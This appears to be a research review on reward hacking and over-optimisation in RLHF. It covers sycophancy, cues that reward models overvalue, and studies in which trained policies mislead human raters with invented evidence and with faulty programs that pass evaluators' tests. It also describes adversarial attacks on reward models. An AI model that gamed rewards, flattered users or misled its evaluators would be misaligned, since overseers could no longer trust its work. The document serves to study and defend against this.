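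Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to inputs outside the training range. If answers with more of some feature were consistently better in the comparisons, the proxy keeps giving higher scores for more of that feature after it stops improving the answers. The overlap derivation shows how this exploitation by exaggeration can arise, but Gao and colleagues did not test which features were responsible.

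The explanation fits reinforcement learning better than best-of-n. The original policy wrote the answers in the training comparisons, and best-of-n can only pick answers that the same policy might write, although the winning answer is a rare one. Reinforcement learning can change the policy until it produces text that the original would almost never write.

Over-optimisation can occur even when the outputs that the proxy overvalues are initially rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculated the effects exactly for a toy policy with five possible outputs. The proxy overvalued two bad outputs that were rare at first. As optimisation increased, the average true reward rose from about 0.31 to 0.67, then fell to 0.40. Light optimisation mostly shifted the policy towards good outputs because the bad ones were still rare.

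### When a KL penalty fails

Developers usually try to keep a policy near the original by subtracting a penalty from its reward:

r(s) − λ ln(new probability of s / original probability of s)

The term subtracted from the reward is, on average, λ times the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it keeps the policy's answers varied and keeps them similar to those the reward model was trained on.

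The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(s)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer that the reward model overrates by one point becomes e^(1/λ) times as likely as it should be, relative to the others. This factor is 2.7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concluded that the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty falls.

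In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training early did. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a penalty can fail completely. They wrote the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error X, and found that the outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast errors get rarer as they get larger. The tail is heavy if, for every t above zero,

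e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

When the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while barely changing from the original policy.

Suppose a policy changes only in that once in 100,000 answers it writes something the proxy overrates by more than a million points. This raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. If a share a of the policy's answers now comes from a group that originally had probability q, its KL divergence from the original policy is about a × ln(a/q). If the proxy's error X has a heavy tail such as P(X > x) = 1/x², q is one in a trillion and the divergence is about 0.00016 nats. With the light tail P(X > x) = e^(−x), the same change produces a divergence of about 10 nats.

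When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit an even larger and rarer error and incur a smaller penalty, so no penalty of this kind, however strict, prevents the exploit. The other 99.999 per cent of its answers stay the same, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Despite the name, the result is only that the optimised policy is no better than the original.

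They also proved that the true value of the best policy rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty, provided that the error and the true value both have light tails, the error is independent of the true value, and there is no upper limit to how good an answer can be. The error's tail also matters if the developer simply keeps every answer that scores above some threshold. An extremely high score is nearly always due to one huge error if errors are heavy-tailed, but usually requires real quality as well if they are light-tailed.

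To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these 1 per cent of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a tiny gain for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

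If the theorem's other assumptions held, light tails should therefore have protected such models. But the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments, so either those proxies had heavier tails or another assumption failed, most likely independence, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. A reward that keeps rising with some cue violates independence, because the answers with the most of that cue have both the largest errors and, past some point, the lowest quality.

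The theory of heavy tails also shows only that these bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A reward model with a fixed maximum score can't have a heavy tail. But staying near the original policy gives little protection if the proxy overrates something the policy already does often. In another version of the five-output example, the proxy's largest error was on a common output, and even a restricted search ended with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

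### How much optimisation current reward models can bear

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation unavoidable when the reward comes from a learned model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of data affects how far a developer can optimise before this happens. They repeated the gold-reward design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new questions, with 8,192 answers to each.

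Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain that any method can get from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K. The ceiling grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about a quarter.

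The experiments agreed well with this. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula remains uncertain for that proxy. Growth was also slow when noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers selected and reweighted existing answers but trained no policies, so it is unclear whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning, the method that can move furthest from the original.

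A model's accuracy can fall sharply while its logged KL divergence looks tiny. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If that figure covered whole answers, the chance of a correct answer could have moved by at most about 6 percentage points from its starting value. The figure is therefore probably an average per token (a word or part of a word), which would add up to a few nats over an answer of several hundred tokens. By the end of training, on a separate 320-question set, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

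### Models as judges

Many developers now ask a language model to judge answers instead of training a network to output a score. In one version, they ask the model whether an answer is good and use the probability it gives to the word "yes" as the reward. This reward can't exceed 1, which rules out heavy tails, but a bad answer can still score close to 1.

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which judges that reasoned first consistently did better on a fixed set of comparisons than judges that answered at once. When policies were trained against the judges, this advantage shrank and often reversed. A judge's rank on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands an optimiser. Similarly, training image classifiers on random noise had failed to protect them from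 noise that an algorithm had adjusted.

Judges have another bias that a policy could exploit. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models favour their own answers and those of models trained on data from related models. The paper uses the economists' term "rent" for the part of a policy's proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't support. A policy from the same family as its judge might earn rent just by writing in the family's style.

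### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO still has a reward, because its formula scores an answer by the logarithm of how much more likely that answer has become. The policy is therefore its own reward model, which Razin's group calls an implicit reward model.

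Direct alignment algorithms over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4, an imperfect proxy for human judges, preferred the trained policy's answers. The curve d(α − β ln d) also fitted these win rates, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for a rise and fall than for that particular curve.

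An implicit reward model can also generalise differently from one with a separate score. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using four ways of agreeing and four of disagreeing. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly. On reworded answers, the models with a separate score still ranked everything correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing.

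In the equations for an ordinary reward model, training raises an answer's reward if its features overlap more with those of the preferred answer than with those of the rejected one. In an implicit model, each part of the overlap also has a multiplier that depends on the exact words and can be negative when they differ. Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one. Eight fixed answers are an extreme case, but implicit models trained on ordinary data also did worse than ordinary models on paraphrases and translations. They did as well or better on unfamiliar subjects, such as mathematics and code for models trained on general chat.

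## Cues that reward models overvalue, 2022 to 2026

Over-optimisation curves show that policies can exploit a reward model, but not which features of the answers are responsible. Researchers can find those features by testing the reward model as they would test a gull chick with dummies. They change one cue, keep the rest of the answer the same and compare the scores.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers to add each of five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The model then rewrote each result to remove the cue. Because rewriting also changes an answer in small, unintended ways, they compared the two rewritten versions with each other. Four reward models scored each pair, and three commercial language models and a panel of people judged it.

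Experiments like this usually report a win rate, the percentage of pairs in which the version with more of the cue scores higher. A win rate shows whether a cue raises or lowers the score, but not by how much. It also can't show whether a larger amount of the cue would raise the score further, because each pair contains only two amounts. Ross-Smith needed rods of seven thicknesses to find the one that gull chicks pecked most.

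### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, then trained policies against those models. On WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions, the policy's average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared rewards among answers of similar length. Only 2 per cent of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27 per cent on a set of conversations and 53 per cent on technical questions, where answers had little room to grow.

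They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The WebGPT policy trained on this formula beat the original policy in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. The other two sets gave similarly close results. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. But such a preference wouldn't fully explain the results, because the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT policy won only 48 per cent of the time, although those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's.

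The training data favoured longer answers much less strongly than the reward model did. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7 per cent of the comparisons, yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. An easily detected cue can apparently dominate the score even if it predicts people's choices only slightly better than chance.

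In the conversation data, the training answers averaged 45 tokens, and the policy's answers grew from 59 tokens to 94, with most of the gain in reward coming from the extra length. The score therefore kept rising past the average length of the training answers, though this doesn't show what happens past the longest one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between length and reward instead of assuming a straight line, which allows for a score that levels off or falls as answers get longer.

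Some newer reward models are biased against long answers rather than towards them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, each about 180 words long. They then padded the correct solutions to about 480 words. An older model did no better than chance on the original pairs but often chose the correct solution once it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded.

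Developers trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers. In Staddon's terms, they supplied the missing negative examples, and the score now starts to fall at an answer length somewhere between 180 and 480 words. The drop is too large, because padding does not make a correct solution wrong.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. An answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a brief correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that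 explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure reflects persuasive writing as well as agreement, because the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the brief correction gave no details. The comparison with the fuller correction is fairer.

Optimising answers against this reward model did not simply make them more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. During reinforcement learning, two measures rose, including how often the policy repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that most of the evidence for such increases is observational and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. (RLHF, reinforcement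 learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy against a reward model built from human choices.)

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from before any assistant training to final release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the earliest versions and present in every later one. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. These results locate the problem in the training that turns a language model into an assistant, but that training includes imitating example answers as well as optimising a reward.

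In the 2025 experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose it at close to the human rate. These tests compare an answer with flattery to one without, so they can't show whether lavish praise would score higher than mild agreement.

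### Formatting and empty openings

Formatting is easier to isolate, because a researcher can remove bold type without changing a word. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a particular pattern, removed it, and had reward models and judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each pattern. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won with GPT-4 Turbo acting as a judge, a smaller model trained as a judge (Skywork-Critic), and a reward model that combines scores for several qualities (ArmoRM). A model that ignored the pattern would choose that version 50 per cent of the time.

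| Pattern | GPT-4 Turbo | Skywork-Critic | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 99.3% | 98.0% |
| List | 75.8% | 88.8% | 50.5% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 97.3% | 55.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% | 77.8% | 34.5% |
| Link | 87.3% | 75.0% | 27.0% |
| Affirmative phrase | 88.8% | 85.0% | 28.5% |

An affirmative opening such as "Certainly!" contains no information about the question. Both judges strongly favoured answers that had one, but ArmoRM usually scored them lower.

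Very little training data can create a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing a list from a set of about 72,000, and lists had a win rate of 51 per cent under the resulting reward model, close to chance. Adding about 100 comparisons in which the list won raised this to 71.5 per cent, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5 per cent.

Lists can make an answer easier to read, so preferring one is not always a mistake. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, but people liked it too, and the models' choices differed from the majority's in only about 15 per cent of pairs. Reward models and people agreed more on this cue than on any of the other four.

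Zhang's test used formatting from ordinary answers, so none of it was exaggerated. An answer with every word in bold might score even higher or much lower. To find out, someone could bold 5, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the same answer and plot the scores.

### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of tone by adding a hedge to short answers: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..." All five reward models preferred wrong answers without the hedge, although a good reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it admits doubt. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

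Technical jargon can also make an answer sound confident. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models disagreed with people about jargon in more than half of the pairs, and about vagueness equally often. In the training data, people had only slightly favoured jargon, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4 per cent of the time when the other did not. Across all five cues, having more of the cue correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

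The hedging test makes answers less confident than usual, not more. Reward models clearly penalise doubt, but the test can't show whether they would score "I am absolutely certain" higher than a plain statement.

### Whether the cues add up

Sharma and colleagues also fitted an additive rule to people's choices between answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. Each feature was scored +1, 0 or −1, and the rule added up the weighted scores and converted the total into a probability with the logistic function. It predicted 71.3 per cent of people's choices in new pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features.

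No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but small effects can build up under such a rule. If one cue gives an answer a 56 per cent chance of winning, all else being equal, two such cues give 62 per cent and ten give 92 per cent. An answer could then win easily without being outstanding in any one respect, much as many faint pixel changes can make an image classifier label a picture of a lorry as an ostrich.

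This is only indirect evidence that the effects of the cues add together. A rule that let features strengthen or weaken each other might have predicted the choices better. Counting each feature as +1, 0 or −1 also hides how much of it an answer has, so the rule can't show whether a cue's effect levels off as the cue increases.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that discouraging one cue can increase another. They trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter but more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy shifted from one overvalued cue to another that was correlated with it. This would be expected if each cue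 contributes separately to the reward and the contributions are summed. But hedges add words, so a policy penalised for length might drop them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score.

The titration method used with gulls' eggs would be a better test. A researcher could find how many extra words raise the score as much as turning a paragraph into a list does, then repeat the comparison with answers in a more confident tone. If the effects of the cues add together, the list should raise the score by the same amount in both comparisons.

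### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Tests of single cues can reveal only biases that somebody thought to look for. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

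One small reward model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56, "felicity" 4.47 and "HOPE" up to 4.16. These are reasonable answers, so the highest scores did not go to an exaggerated stimulus like the striped red rod. Capital letters, an obvious way to exaggerate a word, had no consistent effect. "LOVE" outscored "love", but "WONDER" scored slightly less than "wonder".

The lowest scores, below −9, went to words for murder and rape, as one might expect, but also to "pathologist" and "blacks". Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, possibly because training penalised offensive text in which such words are common. If so, the models treat the word itself as a cue for abuse.

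The rankings differed greatly between models, even models from the same developer, and common tokens tended to score too highly. Searching every token guarantees finding the highest-scoring answer only among one-token answers. There are billions of two-token answers, so Christian and colleagues had to use an optimiser for longer answers.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a preference for agreeable answers affected OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

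OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

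Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user feedback. If feedback is added to the main signal with a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall and training discourages it. Raising the weight to 0.4 puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training makes it more likely.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including mathematics, coding and chat, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their response more weight than the testers' doubts.

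The trial with users was a poor check because it partly relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained to earn thumbs-up will do well in the trial for the same reason that it became sycophantic. OpenAI has not published how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

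### Human raters as the detector

Human raters are detectors too, and a policy trained to score well on a reward model may also learn to mislead them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

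Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training |
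|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. In the first row, people judging the trained policy were less accurate than a coin toss. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on actual correctness, the wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards seem to be responsible, not reinforcement learning in general.

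The trained policies invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. This is closer to mimicry than exaggeration, because a faulty program that passes a student's tests looks just like a correct one, and nothing in the results suggests that students approved it more readily than the best correct program.

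Later work points the same way but provides less direct evidence about people. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training raised the share of answers given the top satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. In tests with a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The ratings measured satisfaction, not accuracy, so they don't show that the evaluators believed the claims. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed the research on sycophancy and noted that it does not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

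### Whether people can reason past a first impression

A person who likes an answer at first can still check it. Careful reasoning has served people well in many situations their ancestors never faced, so people might reject an answer on reflection even if they chose it in a quick vote.

The question-answering experiment gave people little chance to do this. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read. They therefore had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. The correct answers in that experiment came from small groups of people with no time limit, so people can evidently answer such questions when they have time to read, at least if nobody is arguing skilfully for the wrong answer.

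The programming experiment is harder to reconcile with this reply. The students could run the programs and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet they made more mistakes. More checking helps only if it includes checks that the policy hasn't learned to pass. Reasoning can also reinforce a first impression, because people who already like a conclusion may look for reasons to accept it.

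Judge models that reason before giving a verdict have a similar weakness, as their advantage shrank once policies were trained against them. Researchers could test how far people differ by showing raters the same answers for three minutes, thirty minutes and a full day. If more time brought approval of wrong answers back down to the level for the untrained policy, lack of time would be the main problem.

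Reward models learn from whatever judgments developers collect. Wen and colleagues point out that much of this feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a comparison. A reward model trained on such votes learns people's first impressions rather than what they might have concluded later.

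## Attempts to make reward models harder to exploit, 2020 to 2026

Giving raters more time would improve the labels, but a reward model trained on perfect labels could still overrate answers unlike any it was trained on. Researchers have therefore tried to change the reward model itself or the way training uses its scores.

### Capping the score

If the reward stops rising above a certain point, a policy gains nothing by exaggerating beyond it. Pigeons that responded alike to all signals above a certain length had a ceiling of this kind. The simplest way to set a ceiling is clipping, which lowers every score above a limit to that limit. *ODIN* (2024) reports that clipping can reduce exploitation but needs careful tuning, because a very low limit also stops the policy from learning to write better answers.

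Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, proposed a ceiling that the reward approaches gradually. They compare the score r of the policy's answer with the score r₀ of an answer from the original model:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r₀)))

The reward uses the Bradley–Terry formula again. It rises from 0.5 to 0.88 as the new answer's lead grows from 0 to 2 points, and reaches 0.993 at 5 points. Increasing the lead from 5 to 10 points adds less than 0.01.

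Fu and colleagues trained a small policy with this reward and with seven other remedies. A language model then judged each policy's answers against the original model's, with a correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

| Remedy | Win rate | Answer length (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Clipping near the running average | 0.0% | 3.4 |
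| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Gradual ceiling | 70.8% | 1.3 |
| Averaging the parameters of five reward models | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Separating length from quality | 0.0% | 4.1 |

Clipping may have failed because the limit was one standard deviation above the running average score, so it rose as the policy learned to exploit the reward model. Fixed limits worked better in another of the group's tests.

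A gradual ceiling doesn't change which answer scores highest, so a developer who picks the best of 100 answers gets the same one as with the raw score. In reinforcement learning, the ceiling means the ideal policy can favour one answer over another by a factor of at most e^(1/λ), where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. But λ was only 0.005 in this experiment, so the limit was e²⁰⁰, too high to have any practical effect. The benefit must have come from slower or more stable training. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues found that the ceiling did little to improve the policy at its best and mainly kept it good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

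### Adding negative examples

A second approach is to train the reward model on bad answers that it currently scores highly. Brood parasites similarly expose their hosts to eggs that the hosts must learn, or evolve, to reject. Developers have difficulty finding such answers without paying people to read thousands of candidates.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, introduced a method called Adv-RM, which trains a second policy to find them. This adversary relies on two reward models, the target and a reference, with both sets of scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

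1. The adversary writes an answer, and both models score it.
2. If the target's score is above the average for the original policy's answers to that question, the adversary's reward is the target's score minus λ times the reference's score. Here λ is a weight of 8 to 12.
3. If the target's score is below that average, the adversary gets a much lower reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely.
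5. A filter keeps only answers that the target scores above average and on which the two models disagree far more than usual.

With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the reference receives a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 with both receives −27. The adversary is therefore rewarded for finding answers that score well with the target but very low with the reference, which are probably bad. In a test with a gold reward model, 92.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with the full method, but only 16.4 per cent did when the two scores had equal weight. No attacks succeeded without the requirement that the target score the answer above average.

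Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the answer the model scored higher was worse in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of the pairs, respectively. Training a policy too long against the same models produced such pairs only 18 to 24 per cent of the time. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. These answers look more like the patterns that fooled image classifiers than like exaggerated good answers.

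Bukharin and colleagues repaired a reward model by pairing about 1,000 of the adversary's answers with ordinary answers of above-average score and labelling the ordinary ones as better. They then trained a new model from scratch on these pairs and the original comparisons. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their best performance rose only slightly. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

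Adding more than about 1,000 of these answers made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly. The adversary found nothing more after two rounds, but a different adversary or reference model might.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one kind of attack protects against others. In three of their attacks, a program made small edits to a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one, trying up to 256 edited versions at each of 512 steps. The fourth inserted an irrelevant sentence into the preferred answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

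| Trained against | Typing errors and moved words | Swaps guided by the model's parameters | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors and moved words | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

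Training on an attack helped most against that same attack, and no version of the training did much to stop plausible word swaps. The attacks' success rates are high partly because the search was long. Combined training nearly tripled the average number of steps that the first two attacks needed, and a policy in training may search less thoroughly than these attack programs.

The combined method improved the policies slightly. A language model judge preferred answers from a policy trained against the hardened reward model in 46.3 per cent of comparisons, and answers from a policy trained against an ordinary reward model in 42.6 per cent. The rest were ties.

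### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce the advantage of an answer that only one of them scores too highly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the models need to be. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds.

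The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models built from the same language model shared more errors, so averaging five with different origins worked better than averaging five with the same origin. Both worked better than a single model.

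Even the more varied groups of reward models shared errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. All the reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so varying their starting points could not remove a bias in that data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a group of J judges is worth, if ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

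effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent judges.

An optimiser can quickly cancel out such a small gain. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer picks the best of K answers, the expected overrating of the winner, apart from any constant error for that question, is at most

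√(2v ln K)

Here v measures the spread of the group's average error. If four judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, v is a third lower than for a single judge. The limit for one judge choosing among 32 answers is then the same as for four judges choosing among 32^1.5, or about 181.

Disagreement between judges does not reveal errors that they all share. If every judge scores an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. The scores are identical either way, so no method of combining them can reveal the error without outside evidence of quality. In a test on school mathematics, Afrin and Shihab found no weighting of five judges that reliably beat the plain average. Using the average to choose from 32 attempts at each problem gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of problems, although about 37 per cent of problems had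 at least one correct attempt.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that a policy's gains carry over to the gold reward if the reward it trains on is close enough to the gold reward. Averaging several reward models brings the two closer only to the extent that the models' errors differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a harder test of averaging, in which a policy's reward was the average score from four language models from different developers, one of them the policy itself. The policy's accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the average score kept improving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the fixed group of models with all possible rewards that correlate strongly enough with the true reward. This covers more kinds of error, but the developer has to guess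 how strong the correlation is.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Developers can also repeatedly retrain the reward model on people's comparisons of the policy's newest answers. The nearest animal counterpart is the American robin, which learns from the foreign eggs it encounters.

Repeated relabelling could make exploitation correct itself. A policy that finds an overrated kind of answer starts writing it often, so such answers soon appear in the comparisons. People reject them, the reward model learns to score them lower, and the policy stops writing them. On this argument, the reward model only needs to be right about answers the current policy is likely to write.

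Correcting a reward model with new human labels during training works only if people recognise the bad answers, which they often failed to do when policies had learned to argue persuasively for wrong ones. The labels also have to arrive before the policy's behaviour has changed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it. A developer could avoid this by returning the policy to an earlier version after each round of labels and retraining it with the corrected reward model, but that would need more labels and computing for the same progress. Any mistakes made before the correction also have to be reversible.

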